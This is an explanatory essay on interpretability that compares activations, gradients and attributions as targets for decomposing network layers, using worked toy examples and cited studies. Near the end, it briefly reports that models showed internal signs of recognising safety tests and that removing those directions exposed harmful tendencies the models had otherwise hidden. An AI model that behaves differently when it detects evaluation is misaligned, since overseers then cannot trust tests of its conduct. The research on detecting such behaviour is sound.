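# Choosing the target of a neural network decomposition: activations, gradients or attributions

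## What a decomposition is fitted to

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Training, not a programmer, sets the numbers in those steps, so even the people who build a network usually cannot explain why it produced a particular output. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that looks for such explanations. One of its main tools is decomposition, in which a researcher records numbers from inside the network on many inputs, then looks for a set of simpler parts that combine in different ways to reproduce those numbers.

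The researcher first has to choose which numbers to record. Most work uses activations, the values that the network's units output. The main alternatives are gradients and attributions, which both depend on how those units affect the network's output.

### Layers, neurons and the residual stream

Networks consist of layers. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, writes a layer as the map x → σ(Wx + b). The layer multiplies an incoming list of numbers x by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of offsets b, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to each number in the result. A common choice for σ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron is one coordinate of a layer, and its activation is the number it outputs on a given input. The activations of a layer's n neurons form a vector h in an n-dimensional activation space. "Unit" is a broader term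 that covers neurons and also the coordinates of other internal vectors, such as the channels of an image network, each of which applies one small filter across the image.

Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and carries a vector for each token, called the residual stream, through its layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes the stream as a shared channel in which each component reads the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. At any depth, the stream equals the vector for the original token plus everything that earlier components have added. The components are attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which contain the neurons and work on one token at a time. Each MLP neuron adds its activation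 times one fixed vector to the stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*).

After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's score, the higher the probability the model assigns to it as the next token. An image classifier also ends in logits, one for each class of object.

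### Why anyone decomposes a layer

Studying a layer by looking at what makes each neuron fire often works badly, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. It also mentions a neuron in the image network Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. When one fires, an observer can't tell from that alone which of its triggers was present.

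A widely held explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is some property of the input, such as "written in French". Each feature gets its own direction in activation space, and the directions overlap because there are too many for all of them to be perpendicular. Levine gives an example with five features in a plane, whose directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. When two neighbouring features are both present at strength 1, reading off the first gives 1.31, and the extra 0.31 is interference from the second. The network can tolerate such errors as long as only a few features are present at once.

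A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two features stored along perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Both neurons respond to both features, though the features do not overlap and a rotation would separate them. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, rejects superposition as the cause of the best-known polysemantic neurons and argues that most neurons are readable as they stand. The working assumption in decomposition is weaker than either theory: the useful directions in a layer need not coincide with its neurons and may outnumber them.

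### Codes times a dictionary

Imagine a table X with one row per input and one column per unit. A decomposition approximates this table as a product of two others:

X ≈ Z D

Each row of D is a direction in the space of units, and the k directions together form the dictionary. Each row of Z holds the codes for one input, which are the amounts of each direction used to rebuild that input's row. For a single row x, the approximation is x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_k d_k, often with a constant vector added.

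Both Z and D are unknown, so the problem is badly underdetermined. For any invertible k × k matrix R, the codes ZR and the dictionary R⁻¹D give the same product as Z and D. When k = n, the fit can be perfect but useless, because the dictionary can list the original units. Whether a decomposition is informative therefore depends on the extra conditions a method imposes, and the standard methods impose different ones.

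Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts each column's average, then minimises the total squared error ‖X − ZD‖² over dictionaries of k perpendicular directions of unit length. The solution is the k directions along which the data vary most. A layer with n units has at most n perpendicular directions, so PCA cannot give each feature its own direction if the layer holds more than n features.

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), in its most common form, minimises the same squared error but requires every entry of Z and D to be zero or positive. Parts can therefore add to one another but never cancel, which tends to make them easier to interpret. Since the product also can't be negative, NMF can be applied directly to the activations of a ReLU layer, but a table with negative entries has to be transformed first, for example by splitting each column into its positive and negative parts.

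The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network with two stages. An encoder computes the codes, z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c), and a decoder rebuilds the row as x̂ = b + Σ zᵢdᵢ, where each dᵢ has unit length. (W here belongs to the autoencoder, not to the network under study.) Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise the average over inputs of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, weighted by a λ that the researcher chooses, pushes most codes to zero, so that each input uses only a few directions. The dᵢ have a fixed length because otherwise training could shrink the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by making the codes smaller and the directions longer. Some later versions drop the penalty and keep only a set number of the largest codes.

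An SAE's dictionary can be much larger than the layer. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. They had tried several classical methods that search for the best codes separately on each input. They preferred the autoencoder because it scales to very large datasets, and because they worried that a stronger search might recover features from the activations that the network itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder, by contrast, computes roughly what an MLP layer could.

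Researchers often call each learned direction, together with its code, a "feature". Shi and colleagues prefer "latent", because the method is supposed to establish, rather than assume, that the learned directions match the network's own features. Their caution seems right, because the objective rewards a compact description of the table, which need not reflect how the network computes.

(Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "The objective itself justifies the caution: it rewards a compact description of the table, and a compact description need not follow the lines along which the network computes.")

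### Three ways to fill the table

These formulas apply whatever the numbers in X represent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that sparse autoencoders use the same mathematical template as classical sparse coding, with a network's activations in place of images or audio signals. A researcher can equally well use gradients or attributions. The quantity in X is the fitting target, which the dictionary has to reproduce.

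Gradients and attributions also require choosing an explained output y, a single number computed from the network's output, such as the highest logit.

| Fitting target | Entry for unit i on one input | What it is used to learn | Needs an explained output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | hᵢ | what the unit detects | no |
| Gradient | gᵢ = ∂y/∂hᵢ | what would change the output | yes |
| Attribution | hᵢ × gᵢ, in the simplest case | what produced this output | yes |

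If hᵢ rises by a small amount ε, y changes by about gᵢε, where gᵢ is the gradient of y with respect to hᵢ. The attribution hᵢgᵢ uses the same linear estimate to approximate how much y would fall if hᵢ were set to zero. The estimate is exact when y is linear in hᵢ and can be poor otherwise, which is one reason for more elaborate methods such as integrated gradients.

A neuron in the last MLP layer of a transformer illustrates how activation, gradient and attribution are related. Let y be the logit of a fixed token. The neuron adds hw to the residual stream, where h is its activation and w is a fixed vector, and the unembedding computes y as the dot product of the stream with another fixed vector u. If we ignore the rescaling just before the unembedding, the neuron's gradient is w·u and its attribution is h(w·u), which is exactly the amount it added to the logit. The gradient is the same on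 every input, so the attribution varies only through h. For a neuron in an earlier layer, the added vector also passes through later nonlinear steps, so the gradient varies between inputs too.

The choice of target matters because squared error gives the most weight to large values. Shi and colleagues note that an SAE fitted to activations weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, which can differ from how much that direction affects the model's behaviour. Bricken and colleagues knowingly left downstream effects out of their fit, and could then use those effects as a separate check on their latents.

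### Receptive and projective fields

Neuroscientists encountered the same distinction decades earlier. A neuron's receptive field describes what drives it, such as how light at each point of an image raises or lowers its response. In *Network model of shape-from-shading*, Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) trained a network to compute the curvature of simple surfaces from their shading. Its units developed receptive fields surprisingly similar to those of visual cortex cells commonly taken for edge or bar detectors. Someone who saw only these receptive fields could easily have misjudged what the units were for. Lehky and Sejnowski concluded that one must also consider a neuron's connections to later stages, which they named its projective field.

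Receptive and projective fields both have counterparts in calculus. *Derivatives and inverse of cascaded linear+nonlinear neural models* treats the receptive fields of a nonlinear system as rows of a Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each unit's response changes with each part of the stimulus. The gradient g measures how the output y changes with each unit's response, so it captures the part of the projective field that affects y.

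A unit's activation is the output of its receptive field on one particular input, and it carries no information about the unit's effect on later computation. An attribution combines the activation with that effect. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) defines a unit's contribution as the composition of its receptive and projective fields. If attribution is computed as hᵢgᵢ, the product of activation and gradient, it is zero for a silent unit, however strongly that unit could have affected the output, and for an active unit whose gradient is zero. ReLU activations are never negative, but a strongly active unit has a negative attribution if it reduces the output.

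### The explained output and the fitting target

The fitting target and the explained output are easy to confuse, partly because Melander and colleagues call the explained output the "contribution target". In their experiment on ResNet-50, an image classifier, the explained output was the top logit for each of 50,000 photographs. They computed the contribution of every channel in a layer to that logit, then trained an autoencoder to minimise ‖c − Dz‖², where c is the list of contributions for one photograph. The fitting target was therefore c, and the logit itself does not appear in the loss.

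They chose to explain a single output because computing separate contributions to each of the 1,000 class logits would have produced a three-dimensional array of inputs, neurons and logits. Their code also offers the sum of the top few logits, or the entropy of the output, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. Changing the explained output changes the whole table of gradients or attributions, even with the same network and photographs, but does not change the table of activations.

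A method can also use gradients without fitting them. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) built an autoencoder that uses gradients when selecting which latents to keep on each input, but still reconstructs the activation vector.

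## Deciding what must be preserved: one small network decomposed three ways

A network small enough to work out by hand shows what each fitting target keeps and what it loses. Four ReLU units with activations h₁ to h₄ feed a single output:

y = 0·h₁ + 10·h₂ + 5·h₃ + min(h₄, 1)

The output does not depend on unit 1. Units 2 and 3 both raise it, unit 2 twice as steeply. Unit 4 raises it only until h₄ reaches 1, after which the unit is saturated and further activation does not change the output. The table lists four inputs. Attribution here is activation times gradient.

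| Input | Activations | Gradients | Attributions | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (8, 0.5, 0, 4) | (0, 10, 5, 0) | (0, 5, 0, 0) | 6 |
| B | (0, 0.5, 0, 4) | (0, 10, 5, 0) | (0, 5, 0, 0) | 6 |
| C | (8, 0, 1, 4) | (0, 10, 5, 0) | (0, 0, 5, 0) | 6 |
| D | (0, 0, 1, 4) | (0, 10, 5, 0) | (0, 0, 5, 0) | 6 |

The output is always 6, but different units produce it. Unit 2 supplies 5 of the 6 on A and B, and unit 3 supplies 5 on C and D. Unit 4 adds 1 every time. A and B differ only in unit 1, as do C and D, and unit 1 has no effect on the output.

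Real networks can have counterparts to unit 1. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the concepts a model encodes from those it relies on. A model that screens résumés may represent an applicant's gender even though this doesn't affect the score. Melander and colleagues make a similar point about image networks, whose activations represent edges and textures all over a photograph, including those unrelated to the object the network identifies.

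### The activation table

Unit 1 takes the values 8, 0, 8 and 0, so its average is 4 and its variance is 16. The variances of the other units are 0.0625, 0.25 and 0. Unit 1 therefore accounts for 16 / 16.3125, or about 98%, of the total variance.

PCA's first direction is unit 1. Its second is proportional to (0, −1, 2, 0), which contrasts unit 3 with unit 2 and holds the remaining 2% of the variance. Together, the two directions rebuild the table exactly. With only the first, PCA rebuilds A and C as (8, 0.25, 0.5, 4), and B and D as (0, 0.25, 0.5, 4). This keeps 98% of the variance but loses the difference between the two causes of y. Feeding the rebuilt activations into the formula would not reveal the loss, because 2.5 + 2.5 + 1 is also 6.

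The 98% figure depends on subtracting each unit's average first, as PCA does. Without that step, unit 1 accounts for 66% of the total squared activation and unit 4 for 33%. Units 2 and 3, which produce most of the output, together account for just over 1%.

A sparse autoencoder is likely to favour unit 1 for the same reason. Unit 2 has a small activation but a strong influence on the output, and Olmo and colleagues warn that sparse autoencoders tend to neglect such features. A large enough dictionary could still represent unit 2, but the objective doesn't prioritise it.

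*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of direction. A causally disconnected direction varies between inputs but affects nothing downstream. A dormant direction could change the output but does not vary between the inputs under comparison. In the example, both principal directions that PCA keeps are disconnected from y. Moving along one of them, (0, −1, 2, 0), lowers y by 10 through unit 2 and raises it by 10 through unit 3, so y does not change. The direction that raises y fastest, (0, 2, 1, 0), is dormant because 2h₂ + h₃ equals 1 on all four inputs, so PCA drops it.

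That result is so extreme partly because the inputs all give the same y. If y varied, the activations would have to vary along at least one direction that affects it, but PCA would still rank that direction by its variance, not its effect. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) draw a distinction much like the one between receptive and projective fields, describing features as "representations" when looking back towards the input and "actions" when looking forward towards the output.

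### The gradient table

The gradient is (0, 10, 5, 0) on every input. The last entry is zero because h₄ is 4, where min(h₄, 1) is flat. A single direction with a code of 1 on each input therefore rebuilds the entire gradient table.

This table correctly gives unit 1 no weight, but it doesn't show when any unit fires. Unit 3 has a gradient of 5 on A, where it doesn't fire, and the same gradient on C, where it produces most of the output. The decomposition also puts units 2 and 3 into one component, although they never fire together. In larger networks, different inputs switch different ReLUs on and off, so gradients vary and carry some information about the input, but they still don't directly measure how strongly a unit fires.

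Gradients are more useful for predicting what would happen on an unfamiliar input. Suppose a new input E produces (0, 0.5, 1, 4), with units 2 and 3 both active. The gradient on A correctly predicts that raising h₃ from 0 to 1 will add 5 to y, giving 11. The attribution of unit 3 on A is zero, so it doesn't predict this increase.

Units 1 and 4 both have zero gradient, but turning off unit 4 would reduce y from 6 to 5, while turning off unit 1 would do nothing. So we can't use the gradient to tell a unit that never matters from one that has already had its full effect.

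One might try to combine the tables by keeping only directions that both vary and affect later computation. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) do roughly this in *The Local Interaction Basis*. They subtract the average activations, run PCA, drop directions with almost no variance and rescale the rest to equal variance. They then collect the gradients of the next layer's features and drop directions that have almost no effect on those features. They do not subtract the average gradient. In the four-input example, subtracting it would leave a table of zeros.

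The combined method would find nothing if applied to A, B, C and D. The variance filter removes unit 4 and (0, 2, 1, 0), and the influence filter removes the two remaining directions. The method can work with more varied data. On two small test networks, Bushnaq and colleagues found directions that interacted more sparsely than principal components and were more relevant to the computation. They saw no substantial improvement on two language models, including GPT-2 small.

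### The attribution table

The attribution table has two distinct rows, (0, 5, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 5, 0). A decomposition with one direction for each row gives the matching direction a code of 5 and the other a code of 0. This separates the two causes of the same output, which a one-component fit to activations or gradients does not do.

It also makes A identical to B, and C identical to D. If unit 1 represented gender, someone studying this table could rightly conclude that gender had not influenced the output, but could not tell whether the network had detected it. An attribution of 5 also doesn't show whether a small activation was multiplied by a large gradient, as in unit 2, or a larger activation by a smaller gradient, as in unit 3.

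The attributions on each input add up to 5, although y is 6, because they miss unit 4's contribution of 1. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) uses nearly the same example, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which equals min(x, 1). As x goes from 0 to 1, the function rises from 0 to 1, but its gradient at x = 1 is zero, so a method that uses only that gradient assigns x an attribution of zero. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a baseline, recovers unit 4's contribution.

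Even partial saturation can make input times gradient understate an input's effect. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a smooth function that rises by about 0.993 as its input goes from 0 to 1, where its slope is only 0.034. At that point, input times gradient attributes only about 3% of the rise to the input.

Even so, activation times gradient can correlate far better with a unit's effect than activation alone. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, tested several importance scores on 100 photographs with an Inception image classifier. They removed high-scoring filters one at a time and measured the drop in the score of the predicted label. The drop had a correlation of 0.07 with activation and 0.92 with activation times gradient. They caution that the test favours the gradient-based score, because removing one filter at a time resembles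 computing a gradient over a large step. That could explain some of its lead, but activation's correlation was still close to zero.

### Changing the scale of a unit

The numbers inside a network depend partly on arbitrary choices of scale. If we multiply unit 2's incoming weights and offset by ten, its activation on A rises from 0.5 to 5, because ReLU(10x) = 10·ReLU(x). If we also divide its outgoing weight by ten, from 10 to 1, the network computes the same y on every input.

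| Unit 2 on input A | Activation | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| Rescaled | 5 | 1 | 5 |

*Path-Normalized Optimization of Recurrent Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2016) gives the general rule that scaling a unit by a positive number β multiplies its activation by β and its gradient by 1/β, so their product stays the same.

Rescaling unit 2 can change a decomposition of activations considerably without changing what the network does. Scaling it by ten lowers unit 1's share of the variance from 98% to 71%, and scaling it by 100 lowers the share to 2.5%, so unit 2 dominates the first principal direction instead. The gradient direction changes too, from (0, 10, 5, 0) to (0, 1, 5, 0) in the tenfold case, which makes unit 3 look more important than unit 2.

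Dividing every activation by its standard deviation would remove the dependence on scale but add no information about each unit's effect. Unit 1 would still hold a third of the variance, since three units vary and each would count equally.

Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, measured how this affects pruning, which shrinks a network by removing some of its units. One common rule removes the units whose activations vary least. Asiaee rescaled units by factors between 0.01 and 100, leaving each network's function unchanged, and compared the sets of units that the rule kept. Their overlap, the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one, was 0.35. Random selection would give about 0.33.

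Asiaee's alternative multiplies a unit's activation variance by the squared length of its outgoing weights. This score estimates how much the logits would change if the unit's average replaced its activation. Selecting units by this score kept the same ones after every rescaling. In the four-unit network, units 2 and 3 each score 6.25, whatever their scale, and unit 1 scores zero. Unit 4 also scores zero because its activation is constant, so replacing it with its average changes nothing.

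The better score made little difference in a test on DeiT-Tiny, an image transformer. After further training, every pruning method, including random selection, gave accuracy within 0.7 percentage points of the original network's. Scale matters more when the aim is to identify which units the network relies on than when later training can make up for a poor choice of units.

### Rotating the axes

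Rescaling treats each unit separately. A rotation mixes them. Replace h₁ and h₂ with two new coordinates:

p = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and q = (h₂ − h₁)/√2

The term 10h₂ becomes (10/√2)(p + q), so y has a gradient of 10/√2 along each new axis. The attributions are now:

| Input | Units 1 and 2, original axes | p and q, rotated axes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 and 5 | 42.5 and −37.5 | 5 |
| B | 0 and 5 | 2.5 and 2.5 | 5 |

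The rotation changed the individual attributions but not their sum. Each attribution is an activation times its gradient along one axis, so it depends on where the axes point. Summed over all coordinates, these products give the dot product h·g. A rotation R turns h into Rh and g into Rg, and (Rh)·(Rg) = h·g because rotating two vectors together preserves their lengths and the angle between them.

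On the rotated axes, A and B look like different mechanisms, and A appears to have two large, opposing causes. Both appearances result from splitting the irrelevant unit 1 across the two coordinates, so an attribution to a single coordinate is only as meaningful as the coordinate itself.

There is some reason to treat neurons after a ReLU as meaningful coordinates, because the ReLU acts on each one separately. The case is weaker for the residual stream. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) says the mathematics of transformers suggests that the stream's individual coordinates should have no special significance, but that trained models depart from this. It tentatively attributes the departure to Adam, a standard training algorithm that adjusts its step size separately for each coordinate.

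Poorly chosen axes can also mislead someone who tests a direction by intervening on it. Activation patching runs the network on one input while substituting activations recorded on another. Inputs A and B both give y = 6, but copying only p from A into B raises y to 46, which suggests that p carries some important difference between them. The output rises because the patch converts part of the variation in unit 1, which is disconnected, into activation of unit 2, which is dormant for this pair.

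Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in a language model completing sentences with the correct person's name. They searched for directions that influence the output and found one in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the position of a name, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. A large effect under intervention shows that a direction can control the output, but not that the network normally uses it.

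### Matching the target to the job

Someone monitoring a network for a concept usually needs activations, because the concept may matter before it affects the output being explained, or even if it never does. Fel and colleagues note that to refuse a harmful request, a model must recognise it as harmful, so detecting the concept of harm inside a model does not show that the model will produce anything harmful. Deciding whether the model relies on the concept requires some measure of the concept's effect.

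Someone editing a model is mainly concerned with how a feature affects its output. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two learned features that both fired when a model read a question about the colour of grass. The examples that activated them most strongly looked alike, and both features promoted words related to green. Suppressing the first changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the second left it unchanged. The second feature fed later features for numerical colour codes. When the question asked for the code for green, suppressing this feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

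The same team tested whether this kind of information helps in general, using ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to change the answer. A perfect ranking scores 0, and random ordering averages 0.5. The model scored 0.457 when it saw only the text that activated each feature most, and 0.381 when it also saw which later features each one connects to. The gain is modest and the test was small, but the result suggests that activating examples alone are a poor guide to editing.

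The kind of edit matters as well. Gradients are the natural starting point for adding something, since a silent unit can have a large gradient. Attributions are better suited to suppressing something, since that works only if it is present. Unit 3 is silent on A, so turning it off there would change nothing, even though its gradient is 5.

Explaining a single incident also calls for attributions. On A, they pick out unit 2, whereas the activations are largest in units 1 and 4, and the gradients include unit 3, which was inactive. *Circuit Tracing* applies this approach to language models with attribution graphs, which trace the steps of the computation on one prompt.

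Looking for behaviour that has not yet appeared means finding out what the network could do, which favours gradients. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* averages gradients over 1,000 prompts to find a direction for each word in the vocabulary that makes the model more likely to say that word now or later. For a typical concept, these directions held only 6–7% of the variance of the concept's activation vector. Swapping one concept for another along that part put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for an equally large swap along the rest.

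The test favours directions chosen for their effect on words, since the model has to name the concept. But the method also revealed unspoken signs that a model recognised a safety test, such as "fake" and "fictional". Removing the corresponding directions sometimes exposed harmful tendencies that the model had not otherwise shown.

| Job | Target it points to | What it finds in the example | What it would miss |
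|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring for a concept | Activations | Unit 1 separates A from B | Whether the output uses the concept; weak but influential signals, such as unit 2 |
| Editing behaviour | Gradients, or attributions when suppressing something | Raising h₂ by 0.1 adds 1 to y | Saturated units, such as unit 4; with gradients alone, whether there is anything to suppress |
| Explaining one incident | Attributions | Unit 2 supplied 5 of the 6 on A | Concepts present without effect, such as unit 1; saturated causes, unless the method uses a baseline |
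| Searching for behaviour not yet triggered | Gradients | Units 2 and 3 together would raise y to 11 | Which inputs would activate both; effects beyond a flat region, such as the fall in y once h₄ drops below 1 |

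## Decomposing activations to find what units detect

Activations are the easiest target to collect. A researcher runs the network, saves a layer's outputs and fits a dictionary to them.

### From a layer to a list of named latents

The procedure starts with choosing a layer. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* project trained SAEs on every layer of Gemma 3, a family of open language models. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes a wider range of dictionary sizes, up to a million latents, at four depths (25, 50, 65 and 85% of the way through each model). Groups with less computing power choose fewer layers or smaller models.

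The next choice is the sample of text or images. A latent for Korean is unlikely to form if the sample contains no Korean. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) derived conditions that an optimal dictionary must satisfy on its data. One condition is that no latent is active only when a particular other latent is also active. Real SAEs met the conditions on their own training data but increasingly failed them on datasets further from it. The sample should therefore resemble the inputs the researcher wants to explain.

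Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained SAEs on activations from DINOv2, an image network that cuts each picture into 256 patches and carries one vector for each patch and one for the whole picture. Running 4,000 pictures through it yields just over a million activation vectors at each layer. Li subtracted the average vector, divided by the typical size of what remained, and trained an SAE with 6,144 latents for 20,000 steps on batches of 4,096 vectors, so training passed over each vector about 80 times. At layer 6, the SAEs left 10.5% of the variance unexplained and used 552 latents on a typical vector, which is a lot for a method meant to produce short descriptions.

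Language models usually need more data. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early application, used 20 million activation vectors, and the first Gemma Scope dictionaries used 4 to 8 billion. But *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) later got better scores with 50 million by changing the training method.

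Training produces numbered latents without names. To name one, a researcher collects the passages or pictures on which its code is highest and looks for what they share. When there are thousands of latents, a language model usually does this. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 explain each of 100 latents per SAE. They then marked tokens in other passages, some where the latent fired and some where it didn't, and asked Llama to pick out the correct markings using only the explanation, which is easier when the explanation is good.

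A latent's strongest examples can make it look more consistent than it is, because they show only the top of its activation range. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, explanations scored significantly lower on randomly chosen text than on a mixture that included the strongest examples. The latents still scored higher than the alternatives, but a name based on a latent's ten strongest examples may not describe what it responds to when it fires weakly.

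### One dictionary for many questions

Fitting a dictionary to activations doesn't use the model's outputs, so researchers can use the same dictionary to study questions that nobody had in mind during training. Vafaii and colleagues tested dictionaries for Gemma 2 on 113 text classification tasks, limiting each classifier to a single latent. With 524,288 latents, the average accuracy was 78.9% for their dictionary and about 77.4% for the Gemma Scope one. A dictionary of attributions might need retraining for each new output.

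Decomposing activations also reveals information that the network doesn't use, like that in unit 1 of the four-unit network. An auditor would probably want to know that a model represents an applicant's gender even if the score doesn't currently depend on it, since further training could change that.

Activations also connect a direction to its meaning. If a direction raises a classifier's score for class A, whether that is dangerous depends on what belongs to class A. We can't learn this from the gradient or the weights without looking at the inputs.

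In this kind of open-ended discovery, finding a latent is much stronger evidence than failing to find one. If a concept has no latent, the model may lack it or the SAE may have missed it. *Methodological disaster zone*, annotated song lyrics about the field by one of the creators of AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, points out that an SAE has a fixed size and that nobody has shown it reliably finds a model's most general or most common concepts. Checking means changing the set-up and training again, and the annotations estimate that the training compute for Gemma Scope alone cost $210,000 to $350,000.

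### Are directions easier to read than neurons?

The case for a learned dictionary rests on the assumption that its directions make more sense to people than neurons do. Early evidence for this was thin. Bricken and colleagues had one author rate 162 neurons and latents. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger test, with 481 participants and 16,835 responses. The test used 80 neurons from each of two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16, and paired each neuron with a dictionary direction from the same layer.

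In each trial, participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or direction and nine that barely activated it. They then chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. Each participant saw images for only neurons or only directions.

| Experiment | Network | Correct with directions | Correct with neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | 83.5% | 78.8% |
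| II | ResNet50, closer contrast images | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| III | VGG16, closer contrast images | 81.5% | 77.1% |

Participants in Experiment I could succeed without noticing the feature a neuron detects. If a neuron detects fish scales, for example, its strongest images all show fish and its weakest may all show dogs, so participants can simply match the animals. In Experiments II and III, Colin and colleagues chose weakly activating images from the same or related categories. The gap for ResNet50 then grew from 4.7 to 8.9 points. They caution that this only partly solved the problem.

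Directions became easier to recognise in deeper layers, with correlations of 0.35 and 0.38 between accuracy and depth, while neurons showed no significant trend. ResNet50 was also more readable than VGG16 when participants saw directions, but not when they saw neurons.

The dictionaries came from non-negative matrix factorisation, not SAEs. For each neuron, Colin and colleagues took the 300 images that activated it most, factorised the layer's activations on those images into ten directions, and used the direction that was most often the strongest. This probably favours the directions, because each was the dominant pattern among ten candidates, while the neurons were not selected this way. The experiments show that a more readable direction can usually be found near a neuron, but not that a typical entry in a large dictionary is more readable than a typical neuron. Neuron studies from late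 2026 make that second comparison closer than it once looked.

Readable directions matter little if they don't affect the network's output. Colin and colleagues measured this influence by multiplying activation by gradient. In ResNet50, directions and neurons had about the same influence, and in VGG16 the directions had slightly more.

### Four ways a good fit can mislead

Critics of decomposing activations in isolation accept that the resulting directions may be readable, but they object that a dictionary can describe the activations well without identifying the features the network computes with. They give four reasons, each with an example.

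Activations can carry structure from the data even if the network never uses that structure. Suppose a network receives two numbers, x and y, and the point (x, y) always lies on a complicated curve, but the network has learned to treat x and y as unrelated. Its activations will lie on a transformed version of the curve, and a large dictionary will describe that curve in detail, although no later step in the network depends on it.

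Heap and colleagues found something similar in language models. They replaced the weights of Pythia models, which have up to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers and trained SAEs on the activations. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the latents' explanations scored about as well as those from the trained models. A random network has learned nothing, so the readable latents must come from the text and from how any such network processes it. However, latents from random networks tended to fire on only one or a few distinct tokens at every depth, while those from trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. A latent for a single word is therefore weak evidence of learned computation, weaker than a latent for a broad concept.

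Second, a dictionary may divide the right structure in the wrong places. If activations lie along a curve in ten dimensions, an SAE with 500 latents can cover the curve with 500 short segments. The network might instead use 100 directions, most covering longer stretches than the SAE's segments, but a few covering much shorter ones where small differences matter to later layers. The activations alone don't show where those places are. The number of segments also depends on the dictionary size the researcher chooses. Dorrell shows that, as the dictionary grows, the best solution keeps subdividing until every distinct direction in the data has its own latent.

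Compound concepts create a third problem. Suppose a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles by adding a colour vector to a shape vector, with all four vectors perpendicular and of length 1. An SAE with four latents can reconstruct every object perfectly in two ways:

| Dictionary | Active latents per object | Sum of codes |
|---|---|---|
| Blue, red, square, circle | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
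| Blue square, red square, blue circle, red circle | 1 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

The sum is √2 in the second row because the object's vector has length √2 and each compound direction must have length 1. The sparsity penalty favours the compounds at any positive strength, even if later layers use colour and shape separately.

Sparsity doesn't always favour compound latents. If three colours and three shapes are present at once, and a compound latent fires for every pairing, the compounds need nine active latents and the separate factors need six. The SAE's sparsity penalty then favours the separate factors, even though the network could still be using the pairings.

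A related effect appears in real dictionaries. A small SAE may have one latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text, while a larger one has separate latents for its digits and letters. Dorrell shows that the objective forces such splits, so we can infer little about the network from them, including whether it has a general category for base64.

Finally, computing a function approximately leaves by-products in the activations. The critics' example is a layer of ten ReLU neurons that approximates x². Three neurons are enough to see the problem:

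h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(x − 1), h₃ = ReLU(x − 2), y = h₁ + 2h₂ + 2h₃

| x | Activations | y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (2, 1, 0) | 4 |
| 3 | (3, 2, 1) | 9 |

The output depends on the activations only through the direction (1, 2, 2). PCA on these four inputs gives a first direction of about (0.78, 0.57, 0.26), which accounts for 95% of the variance but points 36 degrees away from (1, 2, 2). This first direction gives the most weight to the first neuron, which has the smallest weight in the output.

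In this example, anyone could find the right direction from the output weights. That becomes much harder if a layer of 40,000 neurons computes 80,000 such functions, each using ten neurons. Each neuron would take part in 20 functions on average, and the directions that matter would be hidden among many overlapping by-products. Those by-products might look meaningful, because they would be active on the same inputs as the functions that produced them.

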